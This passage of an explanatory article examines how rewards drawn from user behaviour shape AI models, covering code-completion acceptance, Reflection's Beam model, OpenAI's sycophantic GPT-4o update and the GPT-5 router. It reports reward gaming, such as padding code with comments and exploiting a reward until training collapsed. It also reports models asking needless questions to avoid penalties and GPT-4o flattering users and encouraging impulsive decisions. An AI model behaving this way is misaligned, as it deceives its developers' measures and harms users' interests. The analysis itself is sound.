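If there is no wait, checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, writing the code by hand takes 30 and correcting an accepted suggestion takes 10, the minimum chance of acceptance is 5 / 20, or 25%, the same as in Cursor's example. If correction takes 20 seconds, the minimum rises to 50%. Showing a suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance would then waste time on average, but the simple reward would still favour showing it, because pressing Tab earns 0.75 however much correction follows.

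Whether programmers accept a suggestion depends on what they are doing as well as on the code. In an earlier study by the same team, 21 programmers went back over their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each suggestion, such as thinking or checking documentation. With these labels, a model predicted acceptance correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% without them. Ordinary logs don't contain such labels, so a rejection may mean only that the programmer was busy thinking.

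Mozannar and colleagues also warn that choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance can lower quality, since it may favour fragments over complete pieces of code. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first aimed for the highest acceptance rate for Copilot, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the accepted characters that remain in the code. GitHub also had to add a penalty for comments, because an early version trained with reinforcement learning padded its code with them.

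### When needless questions spread

Training with simulated users can also lead a model to ask needless questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, describes training in which the model helped simulated users with tasks such as customer service. Some users withheld information until the model asked for it, so the model often had to ask follow-up questions. After this training, it also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations.

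Composer asked questions because doing so protected it from penalties, while Beam seems to have extended a useful habit to conversations where it didn't help. A simulated customer who always answers patiently provides little training signal about when to stop asking. This supports Cursor's case for training on real users, although doing so didn't prevent Composer from asking too many questions.

Reflection added two automated graders to the reward for helpfulness. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions. The other penalised withheld content, such as a question in place of an answer, or an unjustified refusal. Reflection multiplied the original reward by a factor from each grader, and set the strength of each penalty according to how often human labels confirmed the grader's flags. It reports that unnecessary questions became less common, but gives no figures.

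The second grader matters because penalizing questions alone could teach a model to guess. A company that rewarded longer conversations might never have added the first grader, since each needless question prompts the user to send another message.

Reflection also collected new human ratings every two weeks, on 200 to 300 prompts answered by the latest versions of the model. It calls such ratings its main defence against a model that learns to exploit its reward, a problem that had made an early version of the training peak and then collapse. Raters valued thorough coverage most in early, weak versions of the model, but later they cared less about coverage and more about staying on the point, so a reward fixed at the start would have kept pushing for coverage.

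### When the approval is real

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes combined to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

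People who pressed the thumbs-up button presumably did like the answers, and those who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it too, so this wasn't a case of frustration misread as satisfaction. Detecting satisfaction more accurately wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because what users liked was a poor guide to what was good for them. But OpenAI hasn't shown how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, and the company describes its explanation as an early assessment.

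Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery before release, and it went ahead because users in the A/B test had responded well. Within two days of the full release, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. This partly supports Cursor's view that real users expose faults, although the A/B test had missed this one with a smaller group of real users.

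OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would help if people grow tired of flattery, but less so with people who come to depend on it, since they may stay satisfied for a long time.

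### Is switching models a complaint?

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with a router, a program that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons for longer. OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. It didn't say how it interpreted a switch or how much weight it gave each signal.

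A user may switch from the fast model to the slow one because the answer was poor, or from the slow one to the fast one because they are tired of waiting, even if the slow answer would have been better. Others switch because they are attached to a particular model. Fortune (2025) reported that when GPT-5 replaced older models, users mourned favourites that had served as therapists, friends and romantic partners. A router that treated every switch as a complaint would confuse these cases, and it would get no data from people who don't know they can choose. OpenAI could find some of the errors by measuring correctness, but only for questions whose answers it can check.

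OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan in December 2025, according to release notes of 11 December cited in Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED report in which an anonymous source said the router had reduced the number of daily users because the reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI said free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and it kept the router for its more expensive Plus and Pro plans.

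Cost may also have been a factor, since the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. If the source is right, the fall in daily users shows that many people disliked the wait, but not that the slower answers were worse.
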